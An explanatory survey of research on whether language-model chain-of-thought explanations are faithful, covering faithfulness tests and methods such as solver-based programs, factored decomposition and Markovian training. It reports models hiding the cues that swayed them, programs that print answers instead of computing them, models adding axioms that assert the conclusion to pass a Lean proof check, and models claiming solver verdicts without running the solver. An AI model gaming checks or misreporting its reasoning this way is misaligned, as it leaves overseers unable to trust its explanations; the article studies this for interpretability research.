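# Methods for making language model explanations faithful by construction, and doubts about them

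## What it means for an explanation to be faithful by construction

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions by generating text one small piece at a time. Since 2022, researchers and users have commonly had these models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. This often improves the answer. The chain of thought also reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, and many people treat it as one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,000 recent papers on the technique and found that 244 treated it as a way of interpreting the model.

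Whether an explanation deserves trust depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects the process that produced the answer. Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation, whether or not it is faithful. A method is faithful by construction when the way it produces an answer forces that answer to follow from the explanation.

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the gap between the two properties with a school word problem. John plans to sell all his toys and buy video games. He has 13 Lego sets, sells them at $15 each, buys eight games at $20 each and has $5 left. The question is how many sets he still has. The model's chain of thought multiplies 13 by 15 to get $195, calculates that the games cost $160, then adds the leftover $5 to the $195 to get $200. The next sentence gives the answer as 0. (The right answer is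 2, since John needed $165, the price of 11 sets.) No step leads from $200 to zero sets. Perhaps the phrase about selling all the toys produced the 0, but a reader can't tell. The break is visible in this case, but a chain of thought that ended on the same number as the answer, without having produced it, would look sound.

### How an answer can bypass its explanation

Let Q stand for the question, C for the written explanation and A for the answer. In ordinary chain of thought the model generates C from Q, and then generates A with both texts in front of it:

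A = f(Q, C)

where f is the language model. Because Q is still among the inputs, nothing obliges the model to use C. It can arrive at A from the question alone, or from some other feature of the prompt, and bypass the explanation.

Two studies from 2023 showed that this happens. Turpin and colleagues planted misleading cues in prompts, for instance by making option A the right answer to every worked example. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the cues, but their reasoning never mentioned them. When the cues favoured wrong answers, the models justified those answers in detail, and accuracy on a suite of tasks dropped by as much as 36%. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues damaged the reasoning itself and found that on many questions the answer stayed the same.

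### Four tests and their limits

Nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning directly, so researchers have no ground truth against which to check a test of faithfulness. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats this difficulty as central to the problem. Researchers instead look for indirect signs that an explanation is unfaithful.

The truncation test cuts the explanation short to see whether the model still gives the same answer. Suppose a model works out 5! by writing "1x2x3x4x5" on one line and the product on the next. If it already answers 120 when given only the first line, it did not need the second. Lanham and colleagues ran the test on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight multiple-choice tasks, cutting each chain of thought after every sentence. On three tasks, all school-level science, the chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10% of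 the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. If the answer stays the same after truncation, the model did not need the missing text, but that text is not necessarily false, since the model might have gone through the same steps internally before writing them down.

In the corruption test, researchers put a mistake into the explanation and check whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues had one model write a mistaken version of a single sentence, then let the original model continue reasoning from there. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) later found that such mistakes changed the answer to only 9.6% of questions under ordinary chain of thought. If the answer changes, the content of the explanation influences it, though other things may influence it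 too. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text or may have corrected the error without saying so. The edited text can also be so unlike what the model normally writes that its response shows little about how it normally works.

The biased-context test, from Turpin and colleagues, adds a misleading cue to the prompt and checks whether the cue changes the answer without being mentioned in the explanation. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues added a remark in which the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy with chain of thought fell by 21.3 percentage points, and they never saw the reasoning mention the suggestion. Making option A correct in all the worked examples lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, so a model barely affected by one cue may be strongly affected by another. The test can reveal an influence that the explanation omits, but it cannot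 show that the stated reasons played no part in the answer.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) base an objection on that last limit. They argue that the biased-context test mistakes incompleteness for unfaithfulness, because any short text must leave out much of what happens in a network. They took chains of thought that failed the test and ran other tests on them, such as replacing the whole chain with three dots. In some models, more than half of the failing chains passed another test. They also sampled many explanations for the same question. When the cue was a professor's opinion, one small model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while two others stayed below 50%. More attempts hardly helped when the cue was hidden in metadata or formatting. The objection is a good reason not to call every such chain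 a fabrication. However, a user normally reads one explanation rather than 16, and would want it to include whatever influenced the answer.

Counterfactual simulatability measures how well a reader of an explanation can predict the model's answer to a changed question. If a model says whales are not fish because they breathe air, a reader will expect it to say the same of dolphins. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) formalises this. A person sees an input x, the model's output and its explanation, and forms a mental model h, which for a new input x′ gives either a predicted output or "cannot tell". Precision is the agreement between these predictions and what the model actually does, while generality concerns how far the explanation supports predictions about other inputs. Because a reader might predict well from common knowledge alone, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model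 Behavior?* (2026) uses two phases to see whether predictions improve once people have seen the explanation. Good predictions show that an explanation carries information about the model's behaviour, but not that the text had any role in producing the answer, since an accurate summary written afterwards would score just as well.

### Where reasoning models stand

The models of 2023 wrote a few sentences of reasoning when prompted. Newer reasoning models produce long chains of thought by default, and they are far more likely to mention the cues that sway them. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without cues pointing to a wrong option. In 10,276 cases, a text cue moved the answer to that option. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, found that the reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence in 69.7% of these cases, with rates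 for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. A second procedure, which combined keyword rules with a panel of three judge models, gave an overall figure of 82.6%.

| Cue | Answers swayed | Acknowledged (Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (keywords and panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
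| Letter an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Key from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the row for the professor's opinion. The keyword rules accept any chain of thought that mentions what the professor believes, whereas the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on that opinion. Comparisons over time have the same problem. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, against 39% in a 2025 evaluation by Chen and colleagues, but attributes the difference to blunter cues, possible updates to the model and a looser criterion. The number of parameters in use predicted almost nothing. Final answers also often omit cues that the reasoning mentions. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the cue, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young interprets this as suppression, but brief final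 answers that leave out most of the working would produce a similar gap.

All of those cues appeared openly in the question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested less conspicuous ones on 15 open models, including the very large DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The cues revealed a user's leanings, such as political ones, either in a plain summary or in raw material such as emails. They reached the model either in the user's message or as the output of a software tool. Gema and colleagues checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those leanings. In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded this less often when the model had to infer the preference, and less often when the cue came through a tool. Gema and colleagues state that this measures what the reasoning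 reports, not whether the reasoning caused the answer.

Evidence on that causal question is thinner for recent models. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) used a variant of the truncation test on small Qwen3 models solving mathematics problems. They cut the reasoning after each step, let the model finish 50 times from that point, and recorded how often it reached a given answer. Two nearly identical steps in one chain both announced a check for errors, but one made no difference while the other raised the chance of the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to pick out the decisive steps from the text alone fell well short of the achievable accuracy. In the smallest model, the share of responses that were likely, from the first step onward, to end correctly rose from 24% to 61% when the long reasoning mode was switched on. This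 shows that no particular written step was decisive in those responses. Du and colleagues go further and conclude that such problems are effectively solved before the response begins, which may go too far because the model still reasoned afresh in each of the 50 continuations.

A correct answer does not guarantee a faithful explanation either. Shen and colleagues had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models. The experts judged 185 of the 790 chains with correct answers to be unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 with wrong answers to be faithful. They relied on signs visible in the text, such as skipped steps, so their labels are indirect evidence of faithfulness. But *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), which uses a quite different statistical measure, also reports no consistently clear link between unfaithfulness and correctness.

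### Why a chain of thought is not in itself an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. In their account, a faithful explanation has sound steps, reaches a conclusion that depends on those steps, and discloses every causally relevant factor. The usual definition of faithfulness doesn't require soundness, so an explanation can be faithful even if the reasoning it reports is bad. The way a model generates text doesn't guarantee any of these three properties.

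Their deeper reason is the architecture. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes information in many components at once and can reach one result by several parallel routes, while a written explanation gives one step after another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to add 36 and 59, it combined something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size with a separate calculation. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Parallel routes also weaken the truncation test, because another route can take over when researchers remove a step.

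Barez and colleagues concede that the evidence about internal mechanisms comes mostly from smaller models. They also consider the view that an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. For example, a doctor can check a diagnosis against a textbook rationale even if the model reached it by matching similar cases. That check is useful, but the doctor learns nothing from it about when the model will fail. They also distinguish causal explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is causal if changing it would change the answer. To be faithful in their sense, it must also leave out nothing relevant, which is much harder to achieve.

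### Removing the bypass

A construction secures the causal part by taking Q out of the final step:

A = s(C)

Here s is a solver, a conventional program, such as a Python interpreter, that runs a formal text and always returns the same result for the same text. In January 2023, Lyu and colleagues described their method, in which a language model writes a program for the solver to run, as a "faithful-by-construction framework". If the Lego reasoning had been such a program, the solver would have returned 200. Both 200 and 0 are wrong, but a reader could trace the 200 to the line that adds 5 to 195.

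The equation doesn't specify how C is produced from Q. A language model still writes C, in what researchers call the translation stage, and a misleading cue can influence that stage just as it can influence ordinary reasoning. *Logic-LM* (2023), which presents a similar system for logic problems, describes its reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". If the formulation is wrong, A still follows from C, but C doesn't correctly represent the question. The project page of the University of Pennsylvania's *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* lists the interpretability of the translation stage as the remaining challenge.

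Surveys tend to group solver-based systems with methods that do not guarantee faithfulness. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) discusses solvers alongside a training scheme that rewards a model for reasoning from which the answer can be recovered without the original prompt. A solver's guarantee holds for every question because of how the system produces its answers, whereas training only makes faithful reasoning more likely. Researchers must measure the effect of training, and it may weaken on questions unlike those they tried. Other methods restrict what the model sees. Factored decomposition, for example, splits a question into subquestions and answers each in a separate context. Such methods guarantee only that a cue absent from a context cannot affect the answer given there, and a language model still produces that answer.

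Radhakrishnan and colleagues say that early work on explanations "faithful by construction", including that of Lyu and colleagues, did not explicitly measure faithfulness. This matters for the translation stage and wherever a language model rather than a solver draws the conclusion. It hardly matters for the step from C to A in a solver system, because the program itself determines the outcome of a corruption test.

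These methods therefore raise two doubts. One is that they reduce accuracy, because a model that must answer through a program or from restricted information loses some of its capability. The other is that they only move the unexplained part from the step that produces the answer to the step that produces the explanation.

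## Turning the question into a program that computes the answer

In Faithful Chain-of-Thought, a system by Lyu and colleagues, the language model writes a text C for the solver that mixes plain-English comments with code. The model gets this format from a few worked examples in the prompt, so the method needs no additional training.

For mathematics problems, the comments follow a fixed scheme. The model breaks the question into numbered subquestions. For each one, it lists any earlier subquestions that the answer depends on and cites support, either words from the question or outside knowledge such as the number of days in a week. It then writes the code that answers the subquestion.

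One test question is about shingling a house. Royce takes 40 minutes more than double Rob's time, Rob takes two hours, and the question asks for Royce's time in minutes. With an ordinary chain of thought, Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI, doubled the 2 and added 40 without converting hours to minutes, then slipped again in the arithmetic and arrived at 120. In the new format it wrote the following program (comments and variable names shortened):

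```
# 1. Rob's time in minutes? (independent; quotes Rob's two hours)
rob = 2 * 60
# 2. Royce's time in minutes? (depends on 1; quotes the comparison)
royce = rob * 2 + 40
# 3. Result (depends on 2)
answer = royce
```

The Python interpreter returns the correct answer, 280. If the model had forgotten to convert the hours, a reader could have found the mistake in the first line of code.

Other tasks call for other languages. To decide whether an apple would sink in water, the model first states the density of each from memory. It then rewrites these statements in Datalog, a language of facts and rules. Without the declarations, and with shorter variable names, the program is:

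```
Has_density("apple", 0.75).
Has_density("water", 1).
Answer() :- Has_density("apple", d1),
            Has_density("water", d2), d1 > d2.
```

The final rule makes the answer yes if the apple's density is greater than the water's. The program puts the apple's density at 0.75 and the water's at 1, so the rule is not satisfied and the answer is no. Anyone can repeat this comparison, but the 0.75 came from the language model, and the solver cannot check it.

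### Where the accuracy comes from

Lyu and colleagues tested the system on ten datasets covering mathematics problems, questions that need several facts or steps, plans for a household robot, and family relationships. Codex translated the questions into programs and also answered them with ordinary chain of thought. In one set of runs it gave one response per question, and in another it gave 40 and a majority vote decided the answer. The table shows accuracy on six of the datasets.

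| Dataset | Chain of thought | Faithful Chain-of-Thought | Chain of thought, 40 votes | Faithful Chain-of-Thought, 40 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 63.3% | 72.3% | 78.0% | 80.0% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 42.1% | 47.2% | 52.0% | 61.4% |
| Date Understanding | 59.9% | 81.6% | 63.8% | 85.5% |
| SayCan (robot plans) | 86.4% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 94.2% |
| CLUTRR (family relationships) | 48.5% | 58.9% | 45.7% | 71.9% |
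| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 72.5% | 63.0% | 79.8% | 65.2% |

With single responses, the new method was ahead on nine of the ten datasets, though on some by less than a point. The exception was StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. There the system did slightly worse than Codex answering without reasoning (63.9%), and voting left it further behind chain of thought. Lyu and colleagues examined questions that only chain of thought got right and found that 29% of the errors were in syntax. They suspect that Codex had seen little Datalog in training. The Datalog in the prompt also seemed to make the English part worse, with irrelevant subquestions in 17% of cases and wrongly recalled facts in 10%. Many StrategyQA questions are hard mainly because they require knowing facts, which a solver can't supply.

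From the overall results, Lyu and colleagues concluded that there is "a strong synergy" between faithfulness and accuracy. Their own experiments suggest a narrower explanation. When they kept the comments and code but had Codex predict the answer instead of running the program, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 50.8 points, to 21.5%. That is far below ordinary chain of thought. When they kept the solver and deleted every comment, accuracy was 72.8%, about the same as with the comments. So on school mathematics the gain came from reliable calculation, and the part of the explanation written for human readers added nothing to it. (On CLUTRR the comments were essential, and accuracy without them was only 9.3%.)

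A later paper, *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026), isolates the same effect. It compared three ways of solving 40 kinds of algorithmic task: the model reasoned in English, wrote code for a computer to run, or wrote code and worked through it itself. Running the code beat English reasoning by 31.6 percentage points, while working through the code without running it gained only 0.15 points. The solver therefore ties the answer to the explanation and also calculates better than the language model, but the better calculation helps only where calculation is the difficulty.

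The gain also shrinks as models improve. Lyu and colleagues repeated the mathematics tests with four other models. Their system's average relative gain over the best other prompting method was 16.1% with the weakest model and 4.6% with GPT-4. By 2025, using a program could lower accuracy. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on four benchmarks of problems in which a solution must satisfy many conditions at once. In 15 of the 24 combinations, having the model write a program for a solver gave lower accuracy than having it solve the problem directly.

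Code execution still helps strong models when they can choose how to use it. CodeAdapt, the method in *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025), lets a model alternate between text and Python over several turns. With it, ordinary models outperformed corresponding reasoning models across eight tasks. But the model still plans and does much of the interpretation in natural language, so the code alone does not determine the answer and is not guaranteed to be a faithful explanation. Requiring everything to go through the program seems to cause much of the accuracy loss in methods that compute the whole answer in code.

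### A program that prints the answer

The guarantee applies only to the code. The solver skips the English comments, and in the main experiments nothing forced the comments and the code to agree. A user who reads only the comments may therefore get a description that does not quite match the computation. Lyu and colleagues tested enforcing some agreement by rejecting any program whose stated dependencies were circular, or whose code used different variables from those the comments listed. Under majority voting, applying all of these rules lowered accuracy by 5.0 points on GSM8K and by 5.9 on SVAMP, another mathematics dataset.

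A more serious objection concerns how the language model writes the code. Lyu and colleagues concede that this translation stage "is still opaque". Suppose a car park holds three cars and two more arrive. One program stores 3 and 2 and adds them. Another just prints 5. Both satisfy the guarantee, because in both cases the solver runs C and C alone determines A. Both also pass the corruption test, since even in the second program, changing the 5 to a 6 changes the output to 6. But the second program doesn't explain how the model reached the answer, because the model worked out the 5, or guessed it, before the program existed.

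Lyu's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models*, advises extra caution about claims that a model is faithful by construction, though it also applies the phrase to Faithful Chain-of-Thought. The caution is well founded, because a program can simply print 5 without computing it. How often models write such programs became a pressing question when reasoning models arrived, since these can solve the whole problem in their chain of thought before writing the program.

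Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models at scheduling, planning and logic puzzles. The prompt told the models to leave the solving to the program. Even so, 85% of the chains of thought did some of the solving, and most of those reached a complete answer. The programs usually ignored that work and computed the answer again. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 took over something from the earlier reasoning:

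- 47 printed an answer that they did not compute. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote 40 of these for a single dataset of meeting plans.
- 88 computed an answer but had some of the decisions already written into the code.
- 28 searched for an answer in an order chosen so that the search would find the one from the chain of thought.

Checking a program's output does not reveal whether the program computed the answer or just printed it. All 26 programs that just printed an answer after a correct chain of thought passed the check. When the chain of thought was wrong, none of the 19 printed answers was correct, whereas 32% of the 84 programs that did their own search found the right answer.

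Printed answers are thus uncommon, at least on these puzzles, and sometimes preventable. Amonkar and colleagues replaced the names, times and durations in two scheduling datasets with placeholders such as Person1 and T1, and supplied the real values only when the program ran, so the model could not work out the answer itself and print it. The model wrote 97% less text solving the problems, with no loss of accuracy. This method works only when a problem's values can be cleanly separated from its structure. It would not help with the apple, where the model has to supply the densities itself.

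A program can also compute its answer from false premises. Lyu and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge explanations that had led to correct answers. The raters found at least 90% of the explanations fully correct for mathematics, planning and sports questions, but only 66.7% for StrategyQA. When one StrategyQA question asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, the system correctly answered yes, but it relied on a statement that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. Bad reasoning often produces the right answer when there are only two to choose from. The ratings are rough, particularly for StrategyQA, because the recruitment site could not select people who knew Datalog and the researchers used Scala programmers instead. The ratings also measure plausibility. The Karachi explanation is faithful in the narrow sense, because the answer did follow from the false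 statement, and a reader who knows some geography can see that the explanation should not be trusted.

### When the program misstates the question

*Logic-LM* brings in a solver suited to each kind of logic problem, such as a theorem prover for first-order logic. On average it improved on chain of thought by 18.4%. Its condition that the formulation be correct is easy to break without anyone noticing. Take a puzzle about five books on a shelf, where the blue book stands to the right of the yellow one. The correct formulation numbers the positions from the left and requires

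blue_book > yellow_book

If the model writes the sign backwards, the solver will return a valid arrangement for a different puzzle. *Logic-LM* feeds the solver's error messages back to the language model so it can correct its work, but a reversed sign produces no error message. In some versions, a language model also translates the solver's output back into English, which adds another step that isn't guaranteed to be correct.

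A model might even misstate a question in a way that makes it easier to answer. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for this in two models from 2025, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, using 203 problems from the FOLIO dataset and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each problem gives premises in English and asks whether a conclusion follows. The model had to turn the premises into axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and then prove the conclusion or its negation in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean can check that a proof follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms match the English. Kim and colleagues count a mistranslation as gaming if it allows a proof that a faithful translation would not.

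In the main set-up, the models wrote the axioms and the proof in one pass. When they were free to choose their answer, 94% to 98% of their definite answers were right, and they reported uncertainty in many other cases. Kim and colleagues then told the models to prove a particular answer, running every problem once in each direction. The models mostly reported failure when asked to prove something false. A judge model examined 124 wrong answers and found that 95 rested on faithful translations. Hinting that a literal translation might not be enough raised the unfaithful share from 16.0% to 34.7%, though the numbers were small. The judge also missed some unfaithful translations, including one in which DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores.

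Kim and colleagues next split the work between two calls to the model. The first wrote the axioms and left the proof blank. The second received this text and the original English, and had to fill in the proof without changing the axioms. GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Of the 105 additions the researchers analysed, 59 asserted the conclusion. These runs tended to include more proof attempts, which suggests that GPT-5 added axioms after failing to complete the proof without them. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms. Its errors came earlier, when it mistranslated the premises.

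One problem shows both behaviours. Its premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and its conclusion is that the United States won the most at the last summer Olympics. The problem lacks a statement linking medals won in a city to medals won at the Games held there. GPT-5 translated the premise accurately, could not complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then reported the answer as uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already referred to the last Olympics, which made the premise and conclusion identical and the proof trivial. It described this effect in its reasoning before choosing that translation. Its answer matched the official one, and the judge model found no fault.

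Splitting the work also lowered accuracy:

| Model | FOLIO, one pass | FOLIO, two stages | Multi-LogiEval, one pass | Multi-LogiEval, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.3% | 69.9% | 72.2% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.6% | 76.4% | 70.5% | 65.7% |

These figures do not measure the drawbacks of using a solver, because a language model did the second stage too. A conventional theorem prover works only with the axioms it receives, so it could not have made GPT-5's additions and would have reported that no proof existed. But it would have accepted DeepSeek-R1's version of the medals premise, because nothing in the formal text is wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their design did not let the model go back to the translation, which may have led to some of the additions.

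Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, used a real solver on harder language. Their 610 examples come from non-disclosure agreements. Each pairs a passage P with a claim H, and the task is to decide whether P entails H, contradicts it or does neither. P entails H if P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable, meaning P cannot be true while H is false. Five language models translated the texts into logic, and the solver Z3 classified the examples. For comparison, the same models also classified the examples without Z3, working from the English in one test and from the logical translation in another.

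| Model | From the English | From the logic, by the model | From the logic, by Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Z3 did worse than the model's own reading of the logic in every row, and only Claude did better with Z3 than with plain English. Part of the gap comes from poor programming. After three rounds of repair, 28.7% of Llama's programs and 23.6% of DeepSeek's were still unusable, but none of Claude's were. Another part arises because Z3 uses only what the translation states, and contracts leave a lot unstated.

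A solver does not guarantee the higher scores in the middle column. The prompt asked the models to classify by running the solver, but they often reported a verdict without running anything, and a real run gave a different result. Wang and colleagues found this in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen after excluding unusable programs. In these cases the model did not get its answer from the formal text, just as it may not get an answer from its chain of thought. A system is faithful by construction only if ordinary software, outside the model's control, runs the program and reports the result.

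The translations also contained invented axioms. In one example, the passage said only that a party must return materials on request, and the claim was that the recipient may keep some confidential information afterwards. The translation added permissions, duties to return material and obligations outlasting the agreement, none of which the passage supports. Some additions were to be expected, because the models had been asked to spell out background assumptions. People also find it hard to judge whether a claim follows or needs a further assumption, which was the main source of disagreement between two trained annotators, who differed on 19% of the labels. A lawyer can at least read an invented axiom in the program and object to it. Wang and colleagues suggest having the solver find the smallest set of added assumptions that would change its verdict, for a lawyer to accept or reject.

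## Limiting what the model sees when it answers

Many questions cannot be expressed in a formal language. Factored decomposition keeps the explanation in English and has a language model do all the answering, but controls what the model can see at each step. This is meant to stop cues in the original question, such as a user's suggested answer, from influencing the reasoning.

### Answering subquestions in isolation

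Radhakrishnan and colleagues use the same model for every step of the method:

1. The model reads the question and lists subquestions. A subquestion may refer to the answer to another one on the list.
2. The model answers every subquestion that is ready to answer. Each one goes into a fresh context, with instructions and worked examples but without the original question.
3. The model reads the new answers and updates the list by copying, deleting or rewriting subquestions.
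4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model signals that it has enough information.
5. The model receives the original question again, together with all the subquestions and their answers, and chooses a final answer.

In one example from Radhakrishnan and colleagues, the question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The model writes subquestions about when each band formed, gets 1996 and 2004, and answers yes. They also tried a version in which the model writes and answers the subquestions in a single context. Both explanations contain the same subquestions and dates for this example. But in the single-context version, the context included the original question when the model wrote 1996. If a user had remarked that the answer was probably no, the remark could have influenced that date. In the factored version, the model that supplied 1996 was given only a question about The Shins.

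The experiment used one assistant model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, and 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. Two of these, HotpotQA and StrategyQA, have questions that take several facts to answer. The others cover elementary science and common misconceptions.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Single-context decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
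| Truncation sensitivity (score) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a suggested wrong answer (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The truncation score is higher when the model needs more of the text to reach its final answer. Factored decomposition did best on all three faithfulness tests in the table, but its accuracy was 4.2 points lower than chain of thought's. With worked examples but no reasoning, the model scored 79.7%, so factored decomposition kept about a third of the accuracy gain from chain of thought.

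Single-context decomposition is harder to rank. It lost more accuracy to the suggested answer than chain of thought did, and far more than the 16.6 points the model lost when it answered without reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues still rate it more faithful than chain of thought because they give the tests equal weight, saying they have no view on which matters most. Anyone worried mainly about hidden bias would rank single-context decomposition last.

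The truncation and corruption scores may also partly reflect the format of the text. A chain of thought often ends by stating its answer, whereas the two dates above leave the comparison to the final step. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models finished solutions to school mathematics problems and corrupted the last third of each. The accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters fell by 76 points when the solutions ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points when Garcia removed that line and kept all the reasoning, so the test had mostly detected where the text stated the answer. Garcia also paired correct working with a wrong final line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 63% to 100% of cases, but a model with 32 billion did so in only about 1%.

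### How the original question gets back in

Factored decomposition hides the original question from the model only while it answers the subquestions. The model still sees the question, and any cue in it, when it lists the subquestions and when it combines the answers. Suppose the user suggests that The Shins did not form first. The model might list only subquestions likely to favour that view, such as whether Paramore's members had played together in earlier bands, and the answers could then mislead even if they were accurate. Or the model might get both bands' formation dates and still answer no. The 9.2-point loss in accuracy isn't enough to tell which of the two steps the cue affected.

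Isolation also causes practical problems. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, then repeated them after failing to get an answer. Occasionally the collected answers supported more than one option, and the explanation did not include a reason for the model's choice.

Few studies have directly repeated this work on newer models, and the problem the method addresses may have changed. According to *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), chain of thought now makes models less likely to adopt a wrong option the user says they like, at least on questions with objective answers. In the 2023 experiment, a suggested answer swayed the model more when it used chain of thought than when it answered directly from worked examples. When a user challenges an answer the model has already given, chain of thought helps some models and hardly affects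 others.

The closest test of the method measures accuracy but not faithfulness. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,433 questions from six datasets. To find which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital, for example, the model names the founding members, then their capitals, then the northernmost of these, answering each subquestion in a separate context. The original question never reappears, and people had checked every list of subquestions in advance. This removes both weaknesses of the 2023 method, but only with human help.

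Compared with direct answering, isolated subquestions raised the accuracy of the six smaller models in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-5.1 and two Gemini 2.5 models, they lowered it in 16 of 18, by up to 7.8 points. Much of the loss seems to come from the isolation itself, because GPT-5.1 never lost more than 1.2 points when it could see all the subquestions at once. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models already break questions down internally. If so, the loss of accuracy from factored decomposition has grown as models have become more capable, although these experiments cannot show whether the gain in faithfulness has changed too.

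### Answering from the reasoning alone

A stricter design removes the original question from the final step. In place of A = f(Q, C), the model must produce

A = f(C)

This resembles the equation for a solver, except that f is still a language model and C is ordinary English. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) train a model to work under this restriction. In a Markovian process, the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the written reasoning.

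During training, the model reads a question and writes several chains of thought. Each one then replaces the question, and the same model has to predict the correct answer from it. The reward is

R = ln p(A | C) − ln p₀(A | C₀)

where p(A | C) is the probability the model gives the correct answer after reading its reasoning. The second term is the same quantity for an untrained copy that reads its own reasoning, C₀. A chain of thought therefore earns a high reward if it makes the correct answer much easier to predict. Training changes both how the model writes its reasoning and how it reads it.

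When asked to add 15 numbers, Llama 3.1 8B at first listed them and gave a wrong total. After training, it wrote out running sums, such as 6 + 89 = 95 and then 95 + 38 = 133. The table compares the untrained model with two trained versions, one of which could still see the question when it answered.

| Dataset | Untrained | Trained, reasoning only | Trained, question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
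| ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| Addition of 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Mean | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

The rise on GSM8K from 19.6% to 57.1% mostly reflects the training, since the version that could see the question improved even more. Hiding the question lowered scores by an average of 3.6 points, the difference between the last two columns. Most of that drop comes from MMLU, where the score fell by 13.2 points, while scores on addition and ARC-Challenge did not fall.

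Across the five datasets, damaging the reasoning lowered the restricted version's accuracy by 8.9 points more than the other version's. This is to be expected, because the restricted version has nothing else to base its answer on. The difference was 25 points on ARC-Challenge, but on addition the restricted version lost slightly less.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, warn that this kind of training can produce reasoning that simply states the answer. Such reasoning would earn a high reward, much like the program that prints 5 without adding anything. *CASE* leaves the question in place but switches off the answer's attention to it. Attention is the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier text. The answer can still attend to the reasoning and, in multiple-choice tasks, to the options. Extra training teaches the model to follow the reasoning even when a misleading cue accompanies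 the question.

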